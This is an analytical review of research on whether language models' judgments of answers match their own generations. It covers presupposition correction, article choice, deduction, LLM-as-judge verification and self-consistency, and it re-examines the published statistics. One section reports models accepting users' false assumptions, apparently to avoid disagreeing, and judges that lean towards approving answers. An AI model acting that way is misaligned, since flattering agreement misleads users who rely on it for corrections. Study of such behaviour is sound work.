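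| Model and dataset | Judging | Generating | Conditional difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Scenarios | 78% | 84% | +94 |
| GPT-4o, Claims | 63% | 38% | +56 |
| LLaMA-8B, Scenarios | 44% | 16% | −16 |
| LLaMA-8B, Claims | 43% | 21% | −17 |
| Mistral-7B, Scenarios | 33% | 2% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B, Claims | 38% | 10% | 0 |

On Scenarios, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption in 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of those it misjudged. This difference of +94 percentage points looks like nearly perfect item-level consistency, but whether it means anything depends on who wrote the replies GPT-4o was judging. The paper describes them only as "model-generated". Most likely each model judged its own replies, because it would be a very unlikely coincidence if GPT-4o's labels for other models' replies were right almost exactly where its own replies had been.

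However, "its own" is a loose description for two of the three models. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.2, but the replies came from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) had collected those replies in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, the source of the Claims dataset.

If the models did judge their own replies, a bias towards one label can by itself create a large conditional difference. The published figures are enough to roughly estimate how often each judge was right about replies that rejected the assumption and about the rest.

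| Model and dataset | Rejections labelled correctly | Other replies labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Scenarios | 99% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, Claims | 95% | 41% |
| LLaMA-8B, Scenarios | 17% | 49% |
| LLaMA-8B, Claims | 20% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, Scenarios | 90% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B, Claims | 38% | 38% |

On Scenarios, GPT-4o recognised nearly all of its rejections but mislabelled about nine in ten of its other replies. A judge that called every reply a rejection would have a conditional difference of +100 and be right about as often as GPT-4o was. GPT-4o's tendency to label replies as rejections could therefore account for its entire conditional difference of +94.

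A less extreme bias could produce the +56 on Claims. Annotators found that 38% of GPT-4o's replies in that dataset rejected the assumption, 41% accepted it and 21% were imprecise. A judge that called a random three quarters of these replies rejections and the rest acceptances would have a conditional difference of about +58, but it would be right only 39% of the time. GPT-4o was right 63% of the time. This accuracy, rather than the +56, shows that GPT-4o could tell many of its replies apart.

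LLaMA-8B's negative values have the same explanation in reverse. A judge that assigned labels at random, calling one reply in six a rejection and splitting the rest evenly between the other two labels, would get about −18 on Claims. LLaMA could therefore get negative values even if its knowledge of politics were sound.

These reconstructions are approximate because the published figures aren't fully consistent. GPT-4o's conditional rates on Scenarios imply that it generated correctly on about 76% of items, but Sieker and Zarrieß report 84%, probably because they copied the generation averages from the earlier studies, which covered more replies than the judges saw. Lachenmaier and colleagues alone had collected 2,646 replies per model to their loaded questions.

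The averages also overstate how well the models judge. Picking one of three labels at random is right a third of the time, and Mistral-7B scored 33% and 38%. Labeling all of its Claims replies as acceptances would have scored 64%. Mistral-7B scores about 30 points higher as a judge, but that comparison is between guessing among three labels and a task in which guessing hardly helps.

### Knowing the fact and using it

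Lachenmaier and colleagues have better evidence on whether correct judgments go with correct replies, because they also asked about the facts directly. They asked a model three times whether each fact was true and three times whether its negation was true. Then they looked at the model's three replies to each loaded question that presupposed the negation. No model labelled its own replies, so a bias towards one label could not produce the association in the same way.

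When GPT-4o had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false assumption in all three replies to 85% of the loaded questions. When it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the assumption in all three replies to 53% of the loaded questions. For LLaMA, the researchers gave each reply two points for a rejection, one for an imprecise answer and none for an acceptance. The share of loaded questions on which LLaMA scored at least four of the six possible points rose from 20% when it got the fact wrong to 52% when it reliably got the fact right. Mistral's replies hardly changed. Even when it had answered all six direct questions correctly, its most common result was to accept the assumption in all three replies.

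Knowing the fact was associated with correcting the user in two of the three models, including the model with −17 in the later study. Changing what the judge has to assess was enough to reverse the sign. The 882 loaded questions concern only 147 facts, so they provide less independent evidence than 882 questions about separate facts would.

GPT-4o still failed to reject the assumption consistently on nearly half of the questions where it reliably judged the assumption false. Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect a tendency to agree with people. GPT-4o answered 90% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 64% when it was no, and for Mistral the figures were 80% and 43%. People avoid contradicting each other to spare embarrassment, and models may have learned to do the same from human text or from training on human preferences. This tendency would keep a model from correcting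 an assumption even when it has the relevant knowledge. It can't fully explain the failures, because LLaMA also mostly failed to reject the assumptions and was hardly more accurate when the right answer was yes.

### "The pear" and "a banana"

All 14 models took the other two tasks. A dash means that the conditional difference is undefined.

| Model | Word choice: judging / generating | Conditional difference | Deduction: judging / generating | Conditional difference |
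|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 60% | −30 | 56% / 48% | −55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% / 78% | – | 54% / 57% | −38 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 20% / 49% | −10 | 53% / 28% | −47 |
| Olmo-2-13B | 99% / 28% | −72 | 36% / 2% | +2 |
| Olmo-2-32B | 97% / 78% | −8 | 49% / 23% | −42 |
| LLaMA-8B | 32% / 45% | −6 | 51% / 3% | +3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 100% / 62% | – | 0% / 0% | – |
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% / 42% | −8 | 54% / 0% | 0 |
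| Phi-4-14B | 92% / 75% | −22 | 45% / 48% | +95 |
| Prometheus-14B | 80% / 64% | −35 | 43% / 44% | +98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% / 100% | 0 | 5% / 32% | +60 |
| GPT-4o | 92% / 67% | −36 | 47% / 50% | +78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% / 97% | −3 | 41% / 69% | +48 |
| GPT-5 | 86% / 100% | 0 | 100% / 100% | – |

On word choice, ten of the fourteen models judged more accurately than they generated, even though the prompt included the two candidate words. None of the conditional differences is positive. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a wrong word may even interfere with choosing the right one.

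The paper's results by item type suggest a less surprising explanation. When the story calls for "the", most models judge almost perfectly but often write "a". When it calls for "a", many models write it almost every time but are somewhat worse at rejecting "the". The models default to "a", perhaps because the word already appears in the story ("a pear and two bananas").

Mixing items of these two kinds is enough to produce a negative value. For example, a hypothetical model might judge 98% of 100 "the" items correctly and generate 30% correctly. On 100 "a" items, it might judge 85% correctly and generate 98% correctly. If judging and generating are unrelated within each kind, then over all 200 items the model generates correctly on 62% of those it judged correctly and 90% of those it misjudged, a difference of −28 points. Mistral-7B's value is −30 and GPT-4o's is −36.

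So the negative values can be explained without interference. A preference for "a" when writing, combined with a different weakness when judging, would produce them. Calculating the conditional difference separately for "the", "a" and "both" would show whether any negative difference remains. The preference for "a" is still a failure of use, because a model that objects to "Jan received a pear" and then writes it is getting the sentence wrong, regardless of its results on other items.

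Some of these values also rest on very few items. Olmo-2-13B has the most negative value, −72, but it judged 99% of items correctly. It generated correctly on every item it misjudged, but there were only about five of these if the conditional rates cover all 504 items. With five successes out of five, the true rate could be anywhere above roughly 48%. GPT-4o misjudged about 40 items under the same assumption, so its −36 is unlikely to be due to chance.

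The zeros for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have another cause. Both models filled every gap correctly, whether or not they had judged the item correctly. The zeros therefore don't show whether the models' judgments predict failure, because there were no failures to predict. They also hide the fact that GPT-5 misjudged 14% of the sentences and Claude 18%, even though both models always got the same contrast right when writing.

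### Conclusions about marbles

On deduction, the conditional differences range from −55 to +98. The problems originate in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, for which Mondorf and Plank (2024) took 12 of them from a psychology experiment. The stated conclusion follows from the premises in half of the problems, so a judge that always gives the same verdict is right on half of them.

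If the 2026 items keep that balance, almost none of the models judged these conclusions much better than chance. Accuracy was between 36% and 56% for every model except GPT-5 and two whose verdicts were mostly or entirely unreadable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3-8B. LLaMA-8B's apparent 48-point advantage as a judge is the difference between 51% accuracy, which is about what guessing would give, and the 3% of colours it filled in correctly.

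For Phi-4 and Prometheus, a correct verdict predicted a correct completion almost perfectly, which wouldn't happen if the verdicts were random guesses. A fixed habit in each role, judging and completing, could explain this. Suppose a model fills the gap with whichever colour the premises mention last. In one problem, a purple marble rules out a white one, the absence of white requires gray, and gray goes with blue. The conclusion "if purple, then blue" follows, and the habit gives the right answer because blue is also the last colour mentioned. In another problem, blue goes with white, white rules out red, and red goes with pink. The stated conclusion, "if blue, then pink", is false, and the habit gives the wrong answer, pink.

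If the other problems work like these two, the model completes the valid half correctly and the invalid half wrongly. If it also judges every problem "True", it is right about exactly the problems that it completes correctly, and its conditional difference is +100. If it always says "False", the difference is −100. In both cases it would judge 50% of the problems correctly and complete 50% correctly. The actual figures are 45% judged correctly and 48% completed correctly for Phi-4 (conditional difference +95), 43% and 44% for Prometheus (+98), and 56% and 48% for Mistral-7B (−55).

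This is a conjecture, since the published tables don't show how often each model said "True". An accuracy as low as GPT-4.1's 41% also doesn't fit, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50% on balanced items. But the conjecture would explain why models that judge at chance show such strong associations in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if their verdicts reflect any grasp of the logic. A simple test would be to ask the judge whether the conclusion *fails* to follow. If Phi-4 still said "True", its +95 would become strongly negative.

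Mondorf and Plank's results make it more plausible that the correct verdicts came without sound reasoning. They had five open models write out their reasoning and asked annotators to check the logic. LLaMA-2-7B reached the correct verdict 47% of the time, but its reasoning was never sound. Mistral-7B was correct 55% of the time, with sound reasoning in 25% of its responses. Sieker and Zarrieß allowed no visible reasoning. GPT-5, which by default reasons before it replies, got every item right in both roles, so the other models' low scores may reflect the one-word answer format more than what those models could do with time to reason. The 180 items (15 times 12) may also be the same 12 problems repeated in different colours, in which case a quirk in one problem would count 15 times.

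### How weak is the coupling?

Sieker and Zarrieß describe judging and generating as often independent at the item level, which would produce conditional differences near zero. On deduction, only LLaMA-8B, Olmo-2-13B and Qwen-3-14B have values near zero, and they completed 3%, 2% and 0% of the conclusions correctly, so there were almost no successes to predict. The other nine values are at least 38 points from zero. "Weakly aligned" fairly describes the study as a whole only in the sense that strong associations with opposite signs don't support a general rule.

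Unreadable replies make the results even less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's +60 on deduction comes from nine readable verdicts, as the previous section explained. The paper's table lists 5% as the share of Claude's completions that were readable, but according to the text it is the share of verdicts. The text must be right, because Claude could not get 32% of its completions correct if only 5% were readable. The paper also seems to treat unreadable replies inconsistently. On deduction, it counts Claude's unreadable verdicts as errors, but on word choice it must have excluded Olmo-2-13B's, because that model has a judging accuracy of 99% although only 87% of its verdicts were readable. Only 38% of Olmo's own word choices were readable, so its 71-point advantage as a judge is close to meaningless.

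Sieker and Zarrieß acknowledge that they used a single wording per task. Olmo-2-7B's result on the word-choice sentences suggests how much this could matter. It judged only 20% of them correctly, though nearly all of its verdicts were readable. Guessing between two labels would get about half right. Unless the test contained far more sentences of one kind than the other, a model can score this low only by detecting the relevant difference and reversing the labels, perhaps because it confused the letters "A" and "N". With other letters, Olmo-2-7B might have been one of the better judges.

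Mistral-7B, Qwen-3-14B and GPT-4o judged over 90% of the word-choice sentences correctly but filled only between 42% and 67% of the gaps correctly. Anyone who saw only their judging scores would have badly overestimated how well they write. The evidence about individual items is much weaker and doesn't establish whether correct judgments predict appropriate use.

### Grammar, without asking for an answer

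Researchers can compare a model's judgments about grammar with its tendency to write grammatically without having it write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If a model gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table", it is more likely to write the correct version. Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better and check whether it picks the one it gave the higher probability.

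Hu and Levy found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that correct judgments often don't predict appropriate use of language. Sieker and Zarrieß summarise the result as showing that a model's stated judgments can differ substantially from what its probabilities imply, and that poor judgments don't prove the model lacks grammatical knowledge. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but Song, Hu and Mahowald reached a similar result with newer ones in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025).

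Song, Hu and Mahowald also added a control that Sieker and Zarrieß's design lacks. They tested whether a model's judgments match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, as they should if the model judges by inspecting its own tendencies. They found no evidence of this.

The grammar studies therefore agree with Sieker and Zarrieß that a particular model's judgment of a particular sentence is a poor guide to what it will do with that sentence. They differ on whether models are better at judging or generating. In Hu and Levy's work, models looked less capable when asked for a judgment than when measured by their probabilities, whereas most models in Sieker and Zarrieß's word-choice task did better at judging. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as generation. Sieker and Zarrieß explicitly asked models which of two words belonged in a gap marked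 "XXXX", which is close to a judgment task. Comparing the probabilities of "the" and "a" after "Of these, Jan received" would be a closer measure of how the models use articles in ordinary writing.

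## Does a model judge other models' answers better on questions it can answer itself?

Exam questions with one right answer are easier to score than word choice, and researchers can show the judge answers that other models wrote. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin et al., Findings of EMNLP 2025) uses 100 questions from each of 21 subtasks. Fourteen are subjects in MMLU Pro, a collection of college-level questions with up to ten options each. Three are sets of school mathematics problems, and the other four involve choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Three relatively weak models (Ministral 8B and two versions of Llama 3.1) answered every question. Eleven other models, mostly stronger, judged whether each answer was correct and separately answered the questions themselves.

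Lin and colleagues found that judges had much higher F1 scores on questions they had answered correctly themselves. F1 combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge approves. The table shows the scores of four judges on MMLU Pro.

| Judge | F1 on questions it answered correctly | F1 on questions it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89 | 33 |
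| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91 | 35 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86 | 55 |

The gap on MMLU Pro ranges from 32 to 56 points across the eleven judges. This suggests that a model that knows the answer can tell whether another model got it right.

### Why the gap misleads

F1 drops when fewer of the candidate answers are right, even if the judge's behavior doesn't change. A judge that approved every answer would score 82 if 70% of the candidates were right and 33 if only 20% were. Weaker models usually also fail the questions that a strong judge gets wrong, so few of the candidate answers to those questions are right. This would also explain why Gemma 3 4B, the smallest judge, has the highest score on questions it got wrong, since other models probably answered many of them correctly.

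The judges leaned towards approval. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On MT-Bench Writing, where the task is to pick the better of two pieces of writing, the excess was 23 to 36 points.

Lin and colleagues scored judges separately on right and wrong candidate answers. The judges did better on the right ones, whether or not they had answered the question correctly themselves. On wrong candidates they did poorly even where they had produced the right answer, with scores between 0.46 and 0.75 on MMLU Pro and no higher than 0.44 on MT-Bench Writing. For example, a model might choose option C when asked the question and then approve another model's B. The paper calls these figures F1 scores in one place and accuracy in another. If they are F1 scores, the judges rejected only about 30% to 60% of the wrong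 MMLU Pro answers to questions they could answer, because F1 is higher than accuracy when every candidate is wrong.

Lin and colleagues calculated partial correlations between judging and answering, holding the candidate's correctness fixed. Of the 33 values for their three main datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. The remaining datasets were similar, with 46 of 55 values below 0.3.

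These correlations are not enough to support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its answering ability. On MMLU Pro, where each correlation is based on 4,200 verdicts, all eleven are positive, from 0.13 to 0.29, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Such correlations also can't reach 1 when the success rates for judging and answering differ, so the lack of values above 0.5 doesn't prove that the two tasks draw on different knowledge. But even if they do, a weak positive correlation could arise because the same questions are hard both to answer and to judge.

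### Giving the judge its own answer

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose having the judge first answer the question in a separate prompt, then showing it this answer as a reference when it assesses the candidate. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, though unevenly, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5.

| Dataset | Average partial correlation, ordinary judging | Average with own answer as reference | Judges above 0.5 with reference |
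|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.47 | 3 of 11 |
| MMLU Pro | 0.23 | 0.53 | 9 of 11 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.28 | 0.79 | 10 of 11 |

Much of this follows from the construction, because it would appear even if the judge were replaced with a simple program that approves a candidate answer only if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and another model is right on 40 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40. The program's verdict is correct on all 60 questions that the judge answered correctly. On the other 40, it wrongly rejects the 10 right answers. If the two models make the same mistake on 10 of the 30 questions they both get wrong, the program wrongly approves those 10 answers and correctly rejects the other 20. The partial correlation is then 0.67, higher than for any of the eleven judges on MMLU Pro, even though the program only compares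 answers.

MT-Bench Writing has the highest correlations but is the weakest test. Both of its tasks are judgments, since "answering" means choosing the first piece of writing, the second or a tie, and "judging" means deciding whether another model chose correctly. With only three possible choices, a judge that can see its own choice needs to do little more than compare it with the other model's.

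The improvement in catching errors is more interesting than the correlations. On wrong MMLU Pro answers to questions the judge had answered correctly, scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. The ordinary prompt had already told the judge to solve the question step by step before comparing answers, so that instruction can't explain the difference. Perhaps a judge that works through a question with someone else's answer in view drifts towards that answer, which can't happen if it writes its own answer beforehand.

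If the judge's own reference answer is wrong, however, the judge may reject a right answer because the two differ. Lin and colleagues found that the method made judging worse on questions the judge had answered wrongly. On MMLU Pro, it therefore improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

Such a threshold depends on how much the reference helps on questions the judge can answer and how much it hurts on the rest. Suppose it raises judging accuracy by 15 points on the first group and lowers it by 15 points on the second. The gains and losses then cancel out if the judge can answer half of the questions. If the loss were 30 points, the judge would have to answer two thirds correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets, and eleven models are too few to locate it precisely even on this one.

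### Finding the first mistake in a solution

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) uses a harder judging task. GPT-4 and GPT-5, prompted to act as expert mathematics tutors, solved 400 problems from GSM8K and 400 from the more difficult MATH. The models also received a worked solution to each problem and had to give the number of its first wrong step, or −1 if every step was right. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a test set in which people have marked the first error.

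The table's third column is the difference between the first two. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the conditional difference for predicting solving from judging rather than judging from solving.

| Model and dataset | Judged correctly, if the model solved the problem | Judged correctly, if it did not | Difference (points) | Conditional difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
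| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% | +42 | +8 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% | +34 | +3 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% | +38 | +36 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% | +46 | +41 |

On GSM8K, a correct judgment hardly helps to predict a correct solution, because the models solved 95% and 97% of the problems anyway.

Zhang and colleagues used a chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test to estimate how often a difference this large would arise if solving and judging were unrelated. The p-values were below 0.001 in all four rows. But each model did both tasks three times, and the tests count the three runs on 400 problems as 1,200 separate cases. GPT-5 failed to solve GSM8K problems in only about 31 of those cases, and judged about five of them correctly. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's difference runs from 21 to 47 points. If the repeated runs added no information, the interval would widen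 to roughly 11 to 57 points, which still excludes zero.

A more serious problem is that the tests don't control for whether the given solution contains an error. The models judged between 73% and 97% of the error-free solutions correctly but only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. The published rates imply that about 48% of the GSM8K solutions and 39% of the MATH solutions were error-free. Always replying "−1" (no error) would therefore have been correct for about 48% of the solutions on GSM8K and 39% on MATH, while the two models scored 46% and 49% on GSM8K and 35% and 39% on MATH.

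A model that always replied "−1" could also produce this association. It would match GPT-5's results on MATH exactly if 70.5% of the solutions to problems GPT-5 solved were error-free, compared with 24.6% of the solutions to problems it did not solve. That is plausible, since problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared difficulty may influence both outcomes, but they do not compare judging accuracy on solved and unsolved problems separately for flawed and error-free solutions.

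Some of the models' errors may also come from misnumbering the steps. One solution wrongly states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 explained this mistake correctly but placed it in step 3 instead of step 2, so its answer counted as wrong. ProcessBench numbers the steps from zero, so a model that counted from one would be off by one even when it found the right step. This could help explain why GPT-5 solved 97% of the GSM8K problems but located only 5% of the errors in solutions to them.

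GPT-5's score of 30.5% on solving MATH problems is also suspiciously low, barely above GPT-4's 29.8%. One problem that GPT-4 supposedly failed has the answer 21/43, and a grader that compares text can easily mark a correct fraction wrong because of how the model wrote it. The association may well be real, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it comes from the ability to find errors.

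### When the judge solves the problem wrongly

*Variation in Verification* separates right and wrong candidate answers from the start. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times, then judged a sample of one another's answers. The sample contained four right and four wrong answers per model and problem where possible. The paper measures a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

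To find out why judges accept right answers less often on harder problems, the researchers had another model read the judges' explanations. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the candidate, much as in Lin and colleagues' remedy. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections in the hard group of problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. This is the most direct evidence that judges sometimes misjudge answers because they can't solve the problem themselves. It leaves the other 61% of wrong rejections unexplained, and it relies on a model to identify the mistakes.

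On some hard reasoning problems, the judges did worse than a coin flip. Their habit of approving answers that match their own can explain this. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and approves about half of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, it is correct only about 25% of the time. This effect did not appear in mathematics, where two models rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance.

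Better solvers were generally better judges, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of these and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged about 70% correctly. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. These results compare models, so they can't replace an item-level test, but they suggest that even solving a problem nearly every time is sometimes not enough to judge answers to it well.

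### Whose answer the model is judging

The strength of the model that wrote the answer matters at least as much. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same pattern held for a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. According to *Variation in Verification*, weak models tend to make errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model that overlooks a case early on may make no further mistakes.

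Judges may respond partly to how an answer reads. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that nearly all judges were more likely to call an answer incorrect when the researchers made the accompanying reasoning less fluent. Adding false content strengthened the effect. If a judge catches weak models' errors mainly because the answers read badly, its success shows little about whether it could have answered the question itself.

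Lin and colleagues took all their candidate answers from relatively weak models. Their judges would probably have caught even fewer errors in answers from models as strong as the judges.

It also matters whether the two models are related. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured what a user gains by keeping only the answers that a judge approves:

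verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a judge approves are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

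Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions to check whether similarity itself was responsible. A model accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike on average, even if the models came from different families. They describe this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own. A simpler possibility is that similar models make the same mistakes, and a judge accepts a wrong answer because it arrives at the same one itself.

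Shared mistakes can raise item-level consistency while making judging worse, so a higher correlation between judging and answering doesn't always mean more reliable verdicts. In the example of the matching program, both models were wrong on 30 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. If a related model gave the same wrong answer to 20 of them, the program would judge 70 questions correctly instead of 80. But the partial correlation would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, because the judge would also misjudge more of the questions it answered wrong.

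Similarly, training the Qwen3 models to reason raised their solving accuracy by 35 percentage points on average and made them much more useful for judging answers from other model families. But they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models, and judging answers from these sources helped less. Judging helped most in mathematics, logic and sudoku, and least on problems where it requires the same factual knowledge as answering, as expected from the sudoku argument.

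### Newer models

Most of these models are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 from 2024, and Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 from 2025 or shortly before. We can infer little about current models from the exact scores, but the arithmetic of matching answers applies to any judge that compares a candidate answer with its own solution.

There is some evidence that a newer judge still overrates answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that helps students with policy questions. It gave them an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. On individual answers, it agreed with the human raters only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.14). The study is small and did not test whether GPT-5.4 could answer the questions itself, and the human raters may have been too strict. But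 GPT-5.4 had the relevant policy text in its prompt, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain its higher scores.

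## Does a model endorse its own answers when it checks them?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked "What is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce the problem of self-endorsement and proposed a way to measure it.

A judge that always says yes would endorse all its own answers, so Li and colleagues randomized the prompts. In arithmetic, they asked the model for either a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, and it counted as consistent when it judged a deliberately wrong answer "False". In other tasks, such as making a sentence funnier, the model had to pick its own version from two options in random order. A judge that always gives the same reply scores about 50% on either kind of task.

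GPT-4 scored 76% on average, GPT-3.5 scored 79%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, scored 60%. GPT-4's results ranged from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task that required it to stay in character when its instructions conflicted with the character's beliefs. These models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

GPT-4's 76% counts rejections of deliberately wrong answers as consistent, so it isn't the share of its own answers that it approved. A model could also lower its score by correctly rejecting its own mistakes. In one task, models had to change a single number in an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 so that the result became 52. Alpaca-30B judged 97% of such equations correctly but solved only 44% of the problems. A perfect judge would approve the 44% of attempts that succeeded, reject the rest, and reject every deliberately wrong answer, which gives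 a consistency of (44% + 100%) / 2, or 72%. Alpaca scored 71%, so its inconsistency on this task was probably almost all due to rejecting its own mistakes.

By the same reasoning, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly should approve 70% of its answers when it checks them, because a perfect checker approves every correct answer and no others. An approval rate of 95% would mean that the model was missing most of its mistakes.

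Li and colleagues also compared individual answers to trivia questions. Those that passed the model's own check scored 10% higher than those that failed it, so passing was a weak guide to which answers were right.

### Models that reject their own examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

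Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. They failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 represents random guessing, which would misclassify 50%.

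Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed with themselves. They had each model write an example or a non-example of each concept and then classify it in a separate prompt. As with their earlier figures, they reported double the rate at which the models contradicted themselves. The undoubled rates were 32% for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The average across models was 11%.

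In another test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them either properly or with a slight error, and graded the results. The models contradicted themselves in 31% of cases on average, and they ranked very differently than when classifying their own examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the least consistent models in the classification test, were among the three most consistent here. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself in under 5% of cases in the classification test but 43% here. How often a model endorses its own work evidently depends heavily on the task.

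Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on misunderstanding. When a model rejects its own serious answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong. But when a model approves its own wrong answer, the test counts it as consistent.

### Are consistent models more error-prone?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) applied similar tests to ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model named the concept (such as Bayes' rule) behind a test question, wrote something with a specified property, such as a valid example or an incomplete explanation, and then judged whether it had that property. The twelve tests produced 3,951 results covering 491 concepts. On average, the models judged 94% of the examples they had meant to be valid as valid. They recognised only 46% of their deliberately incomplete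 explanations as incomplete.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with medical mistakes. They used a collection of 215 mistakes by AI systems that clinicians had confirmed, such as discussing anxiety with a heart patient who reported chest tightness instead of first urging them to get emergency help. They recorded which mistakes each model repeated, grouped them under 49 medical concepts, and fitted this equation:

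log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

Self-consistency is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Its estimated coefficient, β₂, was 1.116. For a model that repeats 50% of its mistakes, a 0.2 increase in self-consistency would correspond to repeating about 56%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this a dilemma because developers want models to apply concepts the same way when they write and when they check, but the more consistent models repeated more mistakes.

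The evidence for this is thin. The medical analysis left out Gemini 3 Pro, and its 440 combinations of model and concept imply that nine models remained. Treating the concepts as the independent units gives a p-value below one in a million, but accounting for the repeated use of the same few models raises it to 0.036. That figure relies on a large-sample approximation. A t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, a common adjustment when there are only nine groups, gives about 0.07.

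The nine models also differ in many ways besides self-consistency. GPT-4o, for example, is older than most of the others and agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests. If it repeats more medical mistakes because it is older, that would strengthen the correlation even if consistency had no effect. Adjusting for exam accuracy helps only partly, because average accuracy was already 90% and most of the mistakes concern how to handle a conversation with a patient.

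The association disappeared when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model. β₂ fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model was not detectably more prone to mistakes on the concepts where it agreed with itself more. This is the comparison needed to decide which of a model's answers to trust, and it gives no reason to trust or distrust the answers on which the model is consistent.

The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, β₂ is 0.617 and the p-value is 0.24. To count as consistent on this test, a model has to write an explanation with a real gap and then notice the gap. A thorough model might leave no gap and then correctly say that the explanation is complete. In a published example, GPT-5 diagnosed a girl's knee problem, citing her age, her injury and the location of her pain, and then denied that the explanation was incomplete. It may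 have been right, but the test counted this as inconsistent. Many of the medical mistakes are omissions, so thoroughness could make a model look less consistent while also reducing these mistakes, although nobody has tested this.

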